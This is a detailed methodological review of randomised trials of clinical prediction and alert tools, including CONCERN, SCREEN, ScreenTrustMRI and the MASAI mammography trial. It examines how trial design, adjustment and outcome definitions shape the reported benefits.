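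The randomised result gives a rough check on the figure of 2.33. If every examination was of a different person, doctors used the device on 1.8% of registered patients. If those patients had otherwise been at average risk, multiplying their diagnosis rate by 2.33 would have raised the rate for the whole practice by about 2.4%, just above the upper end of the trial's interval. But patients whom doctors choose to examine are surely at higher than average risk. If their risk was three times the average, the rise would have been about 7%, or half that if doctors examined them midway through the year on average. The interval excludes both, so some of the apparent benefit probably comes from which patients doctors chose to examine. A smaller benefit, near the low end of the per-protocol interval, would still fit the randomised result.

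In TRICORDER, giving practices the stethoscopes with training did not lead to more diagnoses, which is what a health service would want to know before buying them. The trial is a poor test of the algorithms because they analysed so few patients. It also had no prompt whose effect could be confused with that of the algorithms, but the lack of one may be why the device had so little effect.

### Warnings from nurses' records

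The CONCERN trial reported a much larger benefit from a tool that required even less of clinicians. Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before blood pressure or laboratory results change, and they respond by checking on the patient more often and writing extra notes. The CONCERN model estimates the risk of deterioration from these patterns. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. It sends no pop-ups, and the hospitals did not change their rules on when to call for help.

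Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals, half to show the icon and half not to. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. The preprint's main results are:

| | Icon shown | Usual care | Hazard ratio (interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
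| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

Cardiac arrests did not differ clearly. The preprint also reports shorter stays, with a ratio of 0.91. The researchers later corrected this ratio to 0.96 (interval 0.93 to 0.99), according to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials by Yin, Li and colleagues (2026).

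Doctors may have noticed the icon, moved patients to intensive care sooner and saved some of them. But a fall of about a third in deaths is a very large effect for a coloured icon, and the way the researchers counted deaths could exaggerate it.

The table counts a death only if the patient had not already had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unexpected transfer to intensive care. The icon could therefore lower the count without preventing any deaths, if it led doctors to move dying patients to intensive care and they died there instead of on the ward. The hazard ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths than expected in the icon group and about 100 more transfers. Such transfers would explain the whole difference only if nearly all of the extra patients transferred died anyway, which is unlikely, though some of them probably did.

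Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any such event. Doctors can write these orders at any time during a stay. If a red icon led a doctor to discuss a patient's wishes and write one, the icon group's results would have excluded a patient who was likely to die.

Randomising wards also failed to keep the groups separate, because patients moved between wards with the icon and wards without it. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A simpler analysis would count every death and assign it to the unit where the patient first arrived. This would dilute any real benefit, but transfers and new orders could not produce a false one.

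If the benefit is real, the icon must have caused it, because the trial added no other prompt and no treatment protocol. Whether the model was necessary is less clear. Its information comes from nurses' behaviour, so doctors may respond to the icon because they take it as a sign that a nurse is worried. A button that nurses could press to display the same red icon would be a simpler alternative, but the CONCERN trial did not test one.

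### Introducing a tool in steps

Hospitals are often unwilling to withhold a new tool from half of their clinics for a whole trial, or unable to introduce it everywhere at once. A stepped-wedge trial suits them because every clinic ends up with the tool, and chance decides only when. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, used this design in cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. They wanted oncologists to hold more *serious-illness conversations*, in which doctors ask patients about their goals and the treatment they would want near the end of life. They sorted the clinics into eight groups, and two groups switched to the tool every four weeks:

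| Clinic groups | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | – | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Second pair | – | – | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Third pair | – | – | – | Tool | Tool |
| Fourth pair | – | – | – | – | Tool |

The design's weakness is that most of the weeks without the tool come early and most of the weeks with it come late, as the table shows. Suppose the tool does nothing, but conversations are becoming more common everywhere, from 1% of visits in the first four weeks to 2% in the next four and so on up to 5%. If all clinics are equally busy, the average is 2% without the tool and 4% with it, so the tool appears to double the rate.

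Analysts therefore compare clinics with and without the tool in the same weeks. A standard model is:

log odds of a conversation = clinic effect + period effect + θ × tool

Here "tool" is 1 if the clinic has the tool in that period and 0 if not, and θ is the effect of the tool. The clinic effect allows for lasting differences between clinics, and the period effect allows for changes over time that affect all clinics alike. Both effects matter in a trial with only eight groups. Lymphoma patients accounted for 4% of visits without the tool and 16% of visits with it because of when their clinic started using it.

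In the first 20 weeks, doctors held conversations at 1.3% of visits without the tool and 4.6% with it. At visits by patients with a high predicted risk of death, the rate rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. Manz and colleagues report adjusted increases of 3.3 and 11.6 percentage points. These match the raw differences to the first decimal place, as would be expected if time had made no difference.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 40 weeks. Among high-risk patients, the rate of these conversations was 3.4% without the tool and 13.5% with it, a raw odds ratio of 4.5. After adjustment for clinic and period, the odds ratio was 2.6 (interval 1.8 to 3.7). Applied to the starting rate of 3.4%, the adjusted ratio would raise the rate to about 8%, rather than the observed 13.5%.

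The tool probably increased the number of conversations, but by less than the raw figures suggest. The adjusted figure could also be too low, because the model treats the tool as having its full effect at once. If doctors take weeks to get used to it, the model may count some of the later improvement as change that would have happened without the tool. The extra months of follow-up can't resolve this, because every clinic had the tool by then, leaving no comparison group.

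Evidence that the conversations changed care is weaker. Among patients who died, 7.5% of those last seen with the tool in place had chemotherapy or a similar drug in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% of the others. The raw odds ratio is about 0.70, and its interval includes 1 (no effect). After adjustment it became 0.25 (interval 0.11 to 0.57), a larger benefit than the adjusted estimate for either high-risk patients (0.37) or the rest (0.84). Given these discrepancies, and because only 24 patients in the control periods had such treatment in their last 14 days, the estimate is too unstable to rely on. Deaths in hospital and the use of intensive care and hospices did not change.

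### Predictions or nudges

Each week, the Pennsylvania tool sent doctors an email comparing how many conversations they and their colleagues had held, and a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk of dying within 180 days. On the morning of a listed patient's visit, the doctor got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless the doctor had opted out. Manz and colleagues can't separate the effects of these parts, but suspect that sending the texts by default mattered most.

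Conversations with patients the model did not flag also rose, from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.1, not far below the 2.6 for flagged patients. The lists and text messages did not cover these unflagged patients, so the model's predictions can't have prompted the conversations directly. Manz and colleagues suggest that doctors became used to thinking about the risk of death. The weekly comparison with peers is another possible cause, because it counted conversations with any patient.

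In absolute terms, though, the increase was far larger among flagged patients, as one would expect if the lists and texts directed doctors' attention. The flagged patients were also the right ones to choose, since 35% of them died by the end of follow-up, compared with 3% of the others. But doctors might have responded just as well to lists based on the type and stage of cancer.

*Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* is the protocol for a later cluster trial that will test some of the parts separately, by assigning nudges to clinicians, to patients, to both or to neither. A machine-learning model classifies all of the roughly 5,500 patients as high risk, so the trial can show which nudges work but not whether the model chooses patients better than a simpler method would.

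### A sepsis alert without AI

The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert based on a fixed rule, with no machine learning. The alert appeared if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped-wedge trial on 45 hospital wards, with another five wards switching on the alert every two months. Nurses and doctors had to acknowledge each alert. On wards that had not yet switched, the rule ran without showing alerts to staff.

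SCREEN ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, and the Covid-19 pandemic began partway through. Critical Care Reviews gives results for 60,055 patients. On wards with alerts, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards without alerts. But after adjustment for ward and period, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (relative risk 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93).

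Before adjustment, there were slightly more deaths on wards with alerts than on wards without them. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* wrongly gives the raw difference as a benefit of only 0.1 percentage points, and objects that this would mean screening 1,000 patients to save one. But a raw comparison is no fairer here than in the cancer clinics. Patients on wards with alerts mostly came later, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, so more of them would be expected to die even if the alerts did nothing.

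The dispute is therefore about how many more patients on wards with alerts would have died without them. The adjusted result implies about 1,100 deaths in total, instead of the 937 that occurred. That estimate is sound if the pandemic affected all wards in similar proportion, because adjusting for the time period can then account for it. The estimate may be wrong if hospitals concentrated COVID-19 patients on certain wards. Hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units, and the investigators excluded those wards for as long as that lasted.

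The other outcomes were mixed. Among patients who triggered the rule, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert and 6.8% when staff couldn't, so the alerts clearly changed care. The share of patients who needed drugs to support their blood pressure was about the same with alerts (2.9%) as without (2.8%), but it was lower with alerts after adjustment (relative risk 0.86). Emergency calls for cardiac arrest, new dialysis and *C. difficile* infections (which often follow antibiotics) were all more common with alerts, even after adjustment. The alerts may have caused these harms while preventing deaths, or the adjustment may not have removed all the effects of the pandemic.

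If the alerts did save lives, a rule that a nurse can apply at the bedside was enough, as long as staff had to acknowledge the warning and knew what to do next. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan a stepped-wedge trial of an AI tool on hospital wards in South Korea. If the control wards have no alert, a fall in cardiac arrests could show that the alert and the staff response work together, but not that the alert needs AI.

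## Trials that randomise only the patients a model flags

Several of the tools described so far changed little because clinicians ignored the flags or had no definite treatment to offer. Investigators can avoid this problem by arranging the follow-up action, such as a scan, themselves. They score everyone, invite the people above the threshold to join a trial, and randomly assign those who agree to either receive the action or continue with usual care.

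A trial that randomises only flagged patients shows whether the action prompted by the flag helps the kind of patient the model selects, and it needs far fewer participants than a trial that randomises everyone the model scores.

### Extra reviews during radiotherapy

The side effects of radiotherapy can send cancer patients to an emergency department. Hong, Eclov and colleagues ran SHIELD-RT at Duke University in North Carolina in 2019 to test whether seeing high-risk patients more often would prevent some of these visits. A machine-learning model used medical records to estimate each patient's chance of needing acute care (an emergency visit or hospital admission) during treatment. It scored 963 courses of radiotherapy, some combined with chemotherapy, and flagged the 311 with a risk above 10%.

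Patients at Duke normally saw a clinician for review once a week during treatment. The investigators randomly assigned each flagged course of treatment to that schedule or to two reviews a week, and doctors could add reviews in either group. Patients needed acute care in 22.3% of courses with weekly reviews and 12.3% with twice-weekly reviews, a difference of 10 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 18.3).

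The second weekly review adds six appointments over a six-week course, so the clinic would hold about 60 extra reviews for each patient it kept out of acute care. The interval around that estimate is wide, from about 33 to 375 reviews.

Only 2.7% of unflagged patients, who kept the weekly schedule, needed acute care. A second weekly review could therefore have lowered their rate by at most 2.7 points, so the model directed the reviews to patients with more to gain. But a clinic without the model might give extra reviews to everyone having chemotherapy alongside radiotherapy, and SHIELD-RT can't show whether the model chooses patients better than that rule would.

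### MRI after a negative mammogram

ScreenTrustMRI used the same design in breast screening. Swedish women aged 40 to 74 are invited for a mammogram every two years. Around 30% of cancers in screened women are *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. MRI finds many cancers that mammograms miss, but it costs too much to offer to everyone.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes AISmartDensity, a tool the investigators built to choose which women should have an MRI. It averages the scores of three neural networks, which estimate a woman's risk of developing cancer within five years, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and how far the image shows signs of a cancer already present. The team set the threshold on older mammograms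 to select the top 8% of scores, and in the trial it selected 6.9%.

Women already under surveillance for high risk could not join, and neither could women whom radiologists had recalled after the mammogram. The numbers at each step were:

| Step | Women |
|---|---:|
| Mammogram scored | 59,354 |
| Flagged and eligible | 4,103 |
| Invited | 3,821 |
| Joined the trial | 1,315 |
| Assigned to MRI | 663 |
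| Had the MRI | 559 |
| Recalled for further tests | 95 |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 36 |

*AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (Strand, 2025) reports that 282 eligible women never got an invitation because image processing was delayed. The control group of 652 women had no extra scan.

The 36 cancers amount to 64 per 1,000 scans (interval 47 to 88). The invasive tumours had a median size of 13 mm, and only three of the 36 cancers had spread to the lymph nodes. The yield was probably higher than it would be in later years, because a first MRI picks up cancers that have built up over several years. The yield was also measured only in the women who were scanned, so it does not use the random assignment.

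Some of these women may not have needed an MRI. For 20 of the 36 cancers, the score for visible signs of cancer was at least as high as both the risk score and the hidden-tumour score. A radiologist taking a second look at those mammograms might have recalled some of the women at a fraction of the cost of an MRI. Salim and colleagues raise this possibility and plan to have radiologists re-read the images. A third trial group, in which radiologists re-read the mammograms and scanned only the women they were still worried about, would have tested it directly.

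### The comparison with breast density

Salim and colleagues conclude that their tool is nearly four times as efficient as choosing women for MRI by breast density. They base this on a comparison with DENSE, a Dutch trial published in 2019 that offered MRI to women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts and found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans.

No one randomised women between the two selection rules, so the ratio of 64 to 16.5 also reflects the other differences between the trials. The Swedish trial also included younger women, and its volunteers may have been at unusually high risk, since 19% had a relative with breast cancer. Its radiologists were also readier to investigate, recalling 170 women per 1,000 scans, compared with about 95 in DENSE, based on its published figures.

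Yields from separate trials are an unreliable way to compare selection rules. Salim and colleagues cite a study of MRI in women at average risk that found 22.6 cancers per 1,000 scans. This is higher than the yield reported for women with extremely dense breasts, but it is hard to believe that selecting women at average risk is the better rule.

DENSE also randomised women at a different point, before contacting them. It assigned 40,373 women and invited only the 8,061 in the MRI group for a scan, of whom 59% had one. Over the next two years there were 2.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women invited and 5.0 per 1,000 in the control group. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect of the invitation.

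The interval cancer rate among the Dutch women who had the scan was 0.8 per 1,000, more than 80% below the control group's rate. This is a per-protocol comparison, which can mislead if women who accept the scan differ from those who decline. In DENSE the difference was probably small, because women who declined had 4.9 interval cancers per 1,000, almost the same rate as women who were never invited.

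ScreenTrustMRI obtained consent before randomisation, so its result applies to women willing to join a trial, most of whom went on to have the scan.

### The 27-month results

The investigators published the main results in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026 and presented them at that year's annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The outcome was "early detection failure". *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) defines this as an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that has reached the lymph nodes. Follow-up lasted 27 months, long enough to include the next routine mammogram. There were 26.1 failures per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

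The control figure corresponds to 17 of the 652 women. The MRI figure corresponds to about three women, but no whole number of women matches it exactly. Three would be 4.5 per 1,000 among the 663 assigned to MRI and 5.4 per 1,000 among the 559 who had it. The MRI figure may come from a statistical model or from a group that leaves out a few women.

Accounts of the trial also differ on whom the MRI figure covers. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026), a Swedish article based on a Karolinska Institute news release, compares women who were offered MRI with women who were not. That would be an intention-to-treat analysis. Hall describes the MRI group as women who had the scan.

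The figure of 4.8 may leave out the 104 women who were assigned to MRI but did not have one. If it does, and those women had failures at the control group's rate, the rate for everyone assigned to MRI would be about 8 per 1,000, and the reduction would be about threefold instead of fivefold.

The estimate depends on very few cancers, with 17 failures in one group and three in the other. A rough 95% interval for the reduction runs from 41% to 95%. MRI very probably prevented failures, but the true reduction could be much smaller or larger than fivefold. If the observed rates are accurate, MRI avoided one failure for every 47 women.

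The result also depends on which cancers count as failures. The total of about three failures implies that the investigators did not count cancers found by the extra MRI. Three of those cancers had spread to the lymph nodes, and about nine of the 35 tumours that surgeons had removed by the interim report measured 17 mm or more. If all nine were invasive and counted as failures, the MRI group would have had about 12 failures, or 18 per 1,000.

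It makes sense to leave these tumours out because the MRI found them earlier than a routine mammogram would have, and counting them would treat early detection as a failure. But this definition treats a 20 mm tumour as a success if the MRI finds it and a failure if the next mammogram does. The outcome therefore measures how many cancers were found late more than how advanced cancers were when women began treatment. The interim paper also gives the size limit as 15 mm in one place and 2 cm in another, so the limit needs checking against the protocol.

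Interval cancers account for most of the difference. Hall reports 19.4 fewer per 1,000 women with MRI, so the control group must have had at least that many, roughly ten times the Swedish average of 2 per 1,000. The trial itself could have caused some of the excess. Women in the control group presumably knew that software had flagged them, and worry might have led some to examine themselves more often or pay for a private scan. A small tumour found that way would count as an interval cancer even though screening had not failed.

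Hall compares the reduction of 19.4 per 1,000 with one of 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. The DENSE figure matches the difference between women who had the scan and the control group, whereas the difference between the randomised groups was 2.5. The relative reduction was around 80% in both trials, for interval cancers in DENSE and for all detection failures in ScreenTrustMRI. MRI seems to work about equally well in both groups of women, and the Swedish women had more cancers to detect.

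The investigators developed the tool and have applied for a patent on it. *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*, a Russian news article by Хусаинов, reports that two of them co-founded a company that makes AI software for breast imaging. The tool has no regulatory approval, and its developers trained it on images from one manufacturer's machines. The trial took place at a single hospital, so repeating it elsewhere, on different equipment, would be more useful than a longer analysis of the same 20 failures.

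### Overdiagnosis

A scan that finds more cancers also finds some that would never have caused symptoms. Women with such a cancer have surgery, and often radiotherapy or drugs, for no benefit. This is *overdiagnosis*, and no one can recognise it in an individual, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find.

Salim and colleagues argue that most of the cancers were found at a useful time, since most were invasive and several had more than one tumour. These features make overdiagnosis less likely than it would be for in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts and made up only five of the 36. Overdiagnosis is still possible, because 33 of the 36 cancers had hormone receptors, which are common in slower-growing tumours, and 71 of the 559 women scanned were 70 or older.

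A randomised trial can measure overdiagnosis by counting all the cancers found in each group. If MRI only brings diagnoses forward, the control group's total should catch up over the years as its cancers are diagnosed. If the MRI group still has more cancers, the excess is overdiagnosis.

After 27 months, the control group had probably still had fewer cancers diagnosed than the MRI group. The MRI group had 36 cancers found by the extra scan and about three later failures. To match that total, the control group would have needed about 21 small cancers found by routine mammography, in addition to its 17 failures. That would be 32 per 1,000 women, about six times the usual yield of a Swedish screening round. Flagged women have more cancer than average, but the MRI group will also have had some small cancers found at its next mammogram, which raises the number the control group would have needed.

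The extra cancers found in the scanned group at this stage include some that would have appeared later and some that never would have. Telling them apart takes years of follow-up, during which the control group must not be offered the same scan. Otherwise, the scan will find harmless cancers in that group too, and the difference between the groups will disappear even though overdiagnosis has doubled.

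Finding more early cancers does not always reduce the number of late ones. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not lower the rate of advanced cancer. Either overdiagnosis or too short a follow-up would produce that pattern. ScreenTrustMRI did find fewer late diagnoses, which is better evidence of benefit than a high detection rate. It is unknown whether fewer women will die, and Gudmundsson reports that the investigators want longer follow-up to find out. The same uncertainty applies to a current trial of a blood test for many cancers, because the trial counts late-stage cancers over three years. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* questions how far such a result should guide screening policy.

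### Two in three women did not take part

Only 34% of the women invited to ScreenTrustMRI joined, so a screening programme cannot assume the same results across all the women it invites. The low uptake does not bias the comparison between the groups, because the investigators randomised women after they had agreed to take part.

The final results cover slightly more women than the interim report: 59,810 mammograms, of which the tool flagged 4,555 (7.6%). According to Gudmundsson, women whom the tool rated as low risk had just under 3 detection failures per 1,000. Suppose that this rate holds for everyone who was not flagged, and that the control group's rate holds for all flagged women. Without MRI, the programme would then have about 280 failures:

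| | Women | Failures without MRI | Prevented if 34% accept | Prevented if all accept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 4,555 | 119 | 33 | 97 |
| Not flagged | 55,255 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 59,810 | 279 | 33 (12%) | 97 (35%) |

A fivefold reduction among participants amounts to a reduction of about one-eighth across the programme. More than half of the failures occur in women the tool does not flag, and improving the scan or attendance would not help these women.

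Acceptance would probably be higher outside a trial. The Swedish trial invited women to join a study in which they had an even chance of a scan, whereas DENSE invited women directly to a scan, and 59% had one. But Salim and colleagues acknowledge that women who volunteer may be at higher risk than those who decline, in which case each scan would prevent fewer failures as acceptance rose.

### Whether the model chooses well

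Because every participant is flagged, the randomised comparison can't show that the flag matters. The outcomes of unflagged patients provide some evidence. An MRI can't prevent more failures than occur, so among women rated low risk it could prevent at most 3 per 1,000, compared with about 21 per 1,000 in the trial. On this outcome, the tool clearly selects patients better than random selection would.

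A screening programme is more likely to be choosing between the tool and breast density, and here the two rules pick largely different women. The counts in the interim report give this breakdown:

| | Flagged by the tool | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extremely dense breasts | 682 | 4,833 |
| Less dense breasts | 3,421 | 50,418 |

The choice depends on the women about whom the rules disagree, the 3,421 whom only the tool selects and the 4,833 whom only density selects:

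failures prevented by switching to the tool = 3,421 × *b*₁ − 4,833 × *b*₂

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of women in each group for whom a scan prevents a failure. If *b*₁ is 21 per 1,000, as in ScreenTrustMRI, and *b*₂ is 4 per 1,000, roughly as in DENSE, the tool prevents about 53 more failures with 1,412 fewer scans. But these values come from different trials, and DENSE counted only interval cancers and included women whom the tool would also have flagged.

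Investigators could measure *b*₂ properly by adding a second randomised comparison among women with extremely dense breasts whom the tool did not flag. If 5 in 1,000 of these women had a failure without MRI and 1 in 1,000 with it, this comparison would need about 2,900 women per group for 80% power. Stockholm would not have had enough such women even if all of them had joined.

A random sample of all unflagged women would show what the tool misses, whatever the alternative rule. Detecting a fall in failures from 3 to 0.6 per 1,000 in that sample would take about 4,900 women per group. Measuring only the yield would take far fewer. If investigators scanned 560 unflagged women and found six cancers, the confidence interval would run from about 4 to 23 per 1,000, well below the 64 among flagged women. But the yield, as in the interim report, would include cancers that would never have caused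 harm.

The investigators have already scored every mammogram, so without new scans they could report how many failures occurred among the 4,833 women with extremely dense breasts whom the tool did not flag. If the rate was 5 per 1,000, the tool would be the better rule on this outcome, because MRI could not have prevented more failures than that. If it was 20 per 1,000, the choice would remain open.

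Even with these additions, investigators would have to randomise everyone to measure a tool's side effects on people it does not flag. For example, women with symptoms might wait longer for an MRI, or a woman might miss a mammogram after learning that software rated her as low risk.

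## Trials that randomise everyone invited to screening

Software that helps read screening mammograms affects every woman who attends, including those it rates as low risk. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, one radiologist instead of the usual two examined the images of women with low scores. A trial of high scorers alone could not have shown whether this led to missed cancers, so the investigators randomised all participants.

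Screening suits this design because radiologists read the images after the women have gone home, and a computer can assign each woman's images to either trial group. The women in MASAI noticed no difference between the groups, so their assignment could not affect how readily they saw a doctor about a lump.

### Why the trial counted interval cancers

Screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but these deaths are too rare and take too long to occur for a trial of reading software to measure. Suppose 3 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years, and the software prevented one in ten of those deaths. A trial would need about 500,000 women per group to have 80% power, and the software would be a decade old by the end of the trial.

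Interval cancers appear within two years of a screening, before the next routine mammogram. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that they are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, and calls their frequency a central measure of how well a screening test works. If better reading catches tumours that would otherwise become interval cancers, fewer women should die, but no trial of AI-supported reading has yet tested whether it reduces deaths.

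Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, because others were invisible or absent at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 82 of them (69%). Software may pick up signs that people can't. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of the model used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. But a radiologist still has to see enough in the image to recall the woman.

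The measure also leaves out some missed cancers. If radiologists overlook a slow-growing tumour, the woman may have no symptoms before her next mammogram, when the tumour is found at a larger size. It then counts as a cancer found by screening. ScreenTrustMRI, the trial of extra MRI scans, allowed for this by also counting tumours that were large or node-positive.

### What happened to each mammogram

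Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the commercial program Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

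The trial team published its results in three stages, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The first was a safety check on 80,033 women. Radiologists found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000 women when they used AI support and 5.1 per 1,000 with standard reading, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

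In the full trial, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 per 1,000 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (interval 1.09 to 1.51). AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. If workload is the number of readings, and every control mammogram was read twice, then about 12% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a second radiologist.

### Reading the primary result

The trial was designed for its third analysis, on interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published it in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

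The investigators had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper limit of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, which met the criterion for non-inferiority but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because that would have required an upper limit below 1.00.

| Claim about AI-supported reading | Upper limit needed | Upper limit found | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
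| It raises interval cancers by less than 20% | Below 1.20 | 1.18 | Shown |
| It lowers interval cancers | Below 1.00 | 1.18 | Not shown |

Interval cancers occurred in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The data are compatible with a true effect of between about 33 fewer and 17 more interval cancers for every 93 under standard reading.

Gommers and colleagues also give a P value of 0.41, which does not mean the trial failed. It matches a test of whether the two rates differ at all, which was not the trial's main question. A rough test against the 20% margin gives a one-sided P value of 0.02, just below the usual threshold of 0.025. With two or three more interval cancers in the AI group, the upper confidence limit would have passed 1.20 and the trial would have failed.

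Much of the coverage nevertheless reported a reduction. AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases". Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* went further and called this the first time AI had improved outcomes for patients with breast cancer. Lund University's announcement lists 12% fewer interval cancers, which is accurate for the women in the trial, but it does not mention that the difference could be due to chance. A European position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

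A 12% reduction is still the trial's best single estimate, and a reduction is more likely than an increase. A trial would need about 590,000 women per group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, for 80% power to detect a reduction of that size.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 versus 89), larger than 2 cm or otherwise locally advanced (38 versus 48), or of a subtype other than luminal A, which tends to grow slowly (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. Even for the largest difference, in non-luminal A cancers, a rough interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08, which includes no difference.

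Because the AI group needed 44% less reading and radiologists are in short supply, a health service can reasonably accept an equal rate of interval cancers. But it has to decide whether the 20% margin was strict enough. A 20% rise would mean about 19 more interval cancers among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, and the trial only narrowly excluded a rise that large.

### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

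Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it (P = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This looks like firmer evidence of benefit than the interval cancers provide, but the investigators had no independent record of who had cancer at the time of the screen. They had to calculate sensitivity from the cancers that came to light:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

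The reported percentages and the numbers of interval cancers imply these totals:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | about 420 | about 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

If all 76 or so extra cancers found at screening were harmless, and AI support prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the reported gain could therefore have arisen without benefiting any woman.

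Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced before the next screen, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval is only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would not have surfaced in that period. Some would have been found at the next routine mammogram, when treatment might have been harder, and the rest are cases of overdiagnosis.

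The European position paper interprets the extra detections favourably, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, the type most often suspected of being harmless. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would also be small and without spread, so tumour type can't establish whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

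As with the extra MRI scans, later screening rounds could help settle this by showing whether the control group closes the gap of about 65 cancers. But women in the control group would have to continue with standard reading, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI. Sánchez notes that neither overdiagnosis nor death from breast cancer was an endpoint in any of the three analyses.

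### Fewer readers or better-informed readers

MASAI changed two things at once. The score decided how many radiologists read a mammogram, which is *triage*, and the marks showed them where to look, which is *detection support*. A trial that separated the two would need four groups:

| | No marks on the image | Marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everyone | MASAI's control group | Not tested |
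| Second reader only for a score of 10 | Not tested | MASAI's AI group |

With only one reader, screening probably misses some cancers that a second would have found. In the Norwegian data, 13% of the cancers found at screening were in mammograms that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, the scores for which MASAI used only one radiologist. Transpara's marks presumably help radiologists find other cancers, and radiologists may also look harder at an image they know to be high risk.

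The trial measured only the combined effect of triage and the detection-support marks, a gain of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Triage might have lowered detection by 0.3 per 1,000 while the marks raised it by 1.7, or triage might not have lowered it at all. If triage did lower detection, a programme with plenty of radiologists could find still more cancers by keeping two readers and adding the marks, but otherwise it would pay for the extra readings without finding more. The interval-cancer result is uncertain in the same way, since harm from triage could have cancelled out a benefit from the marks.

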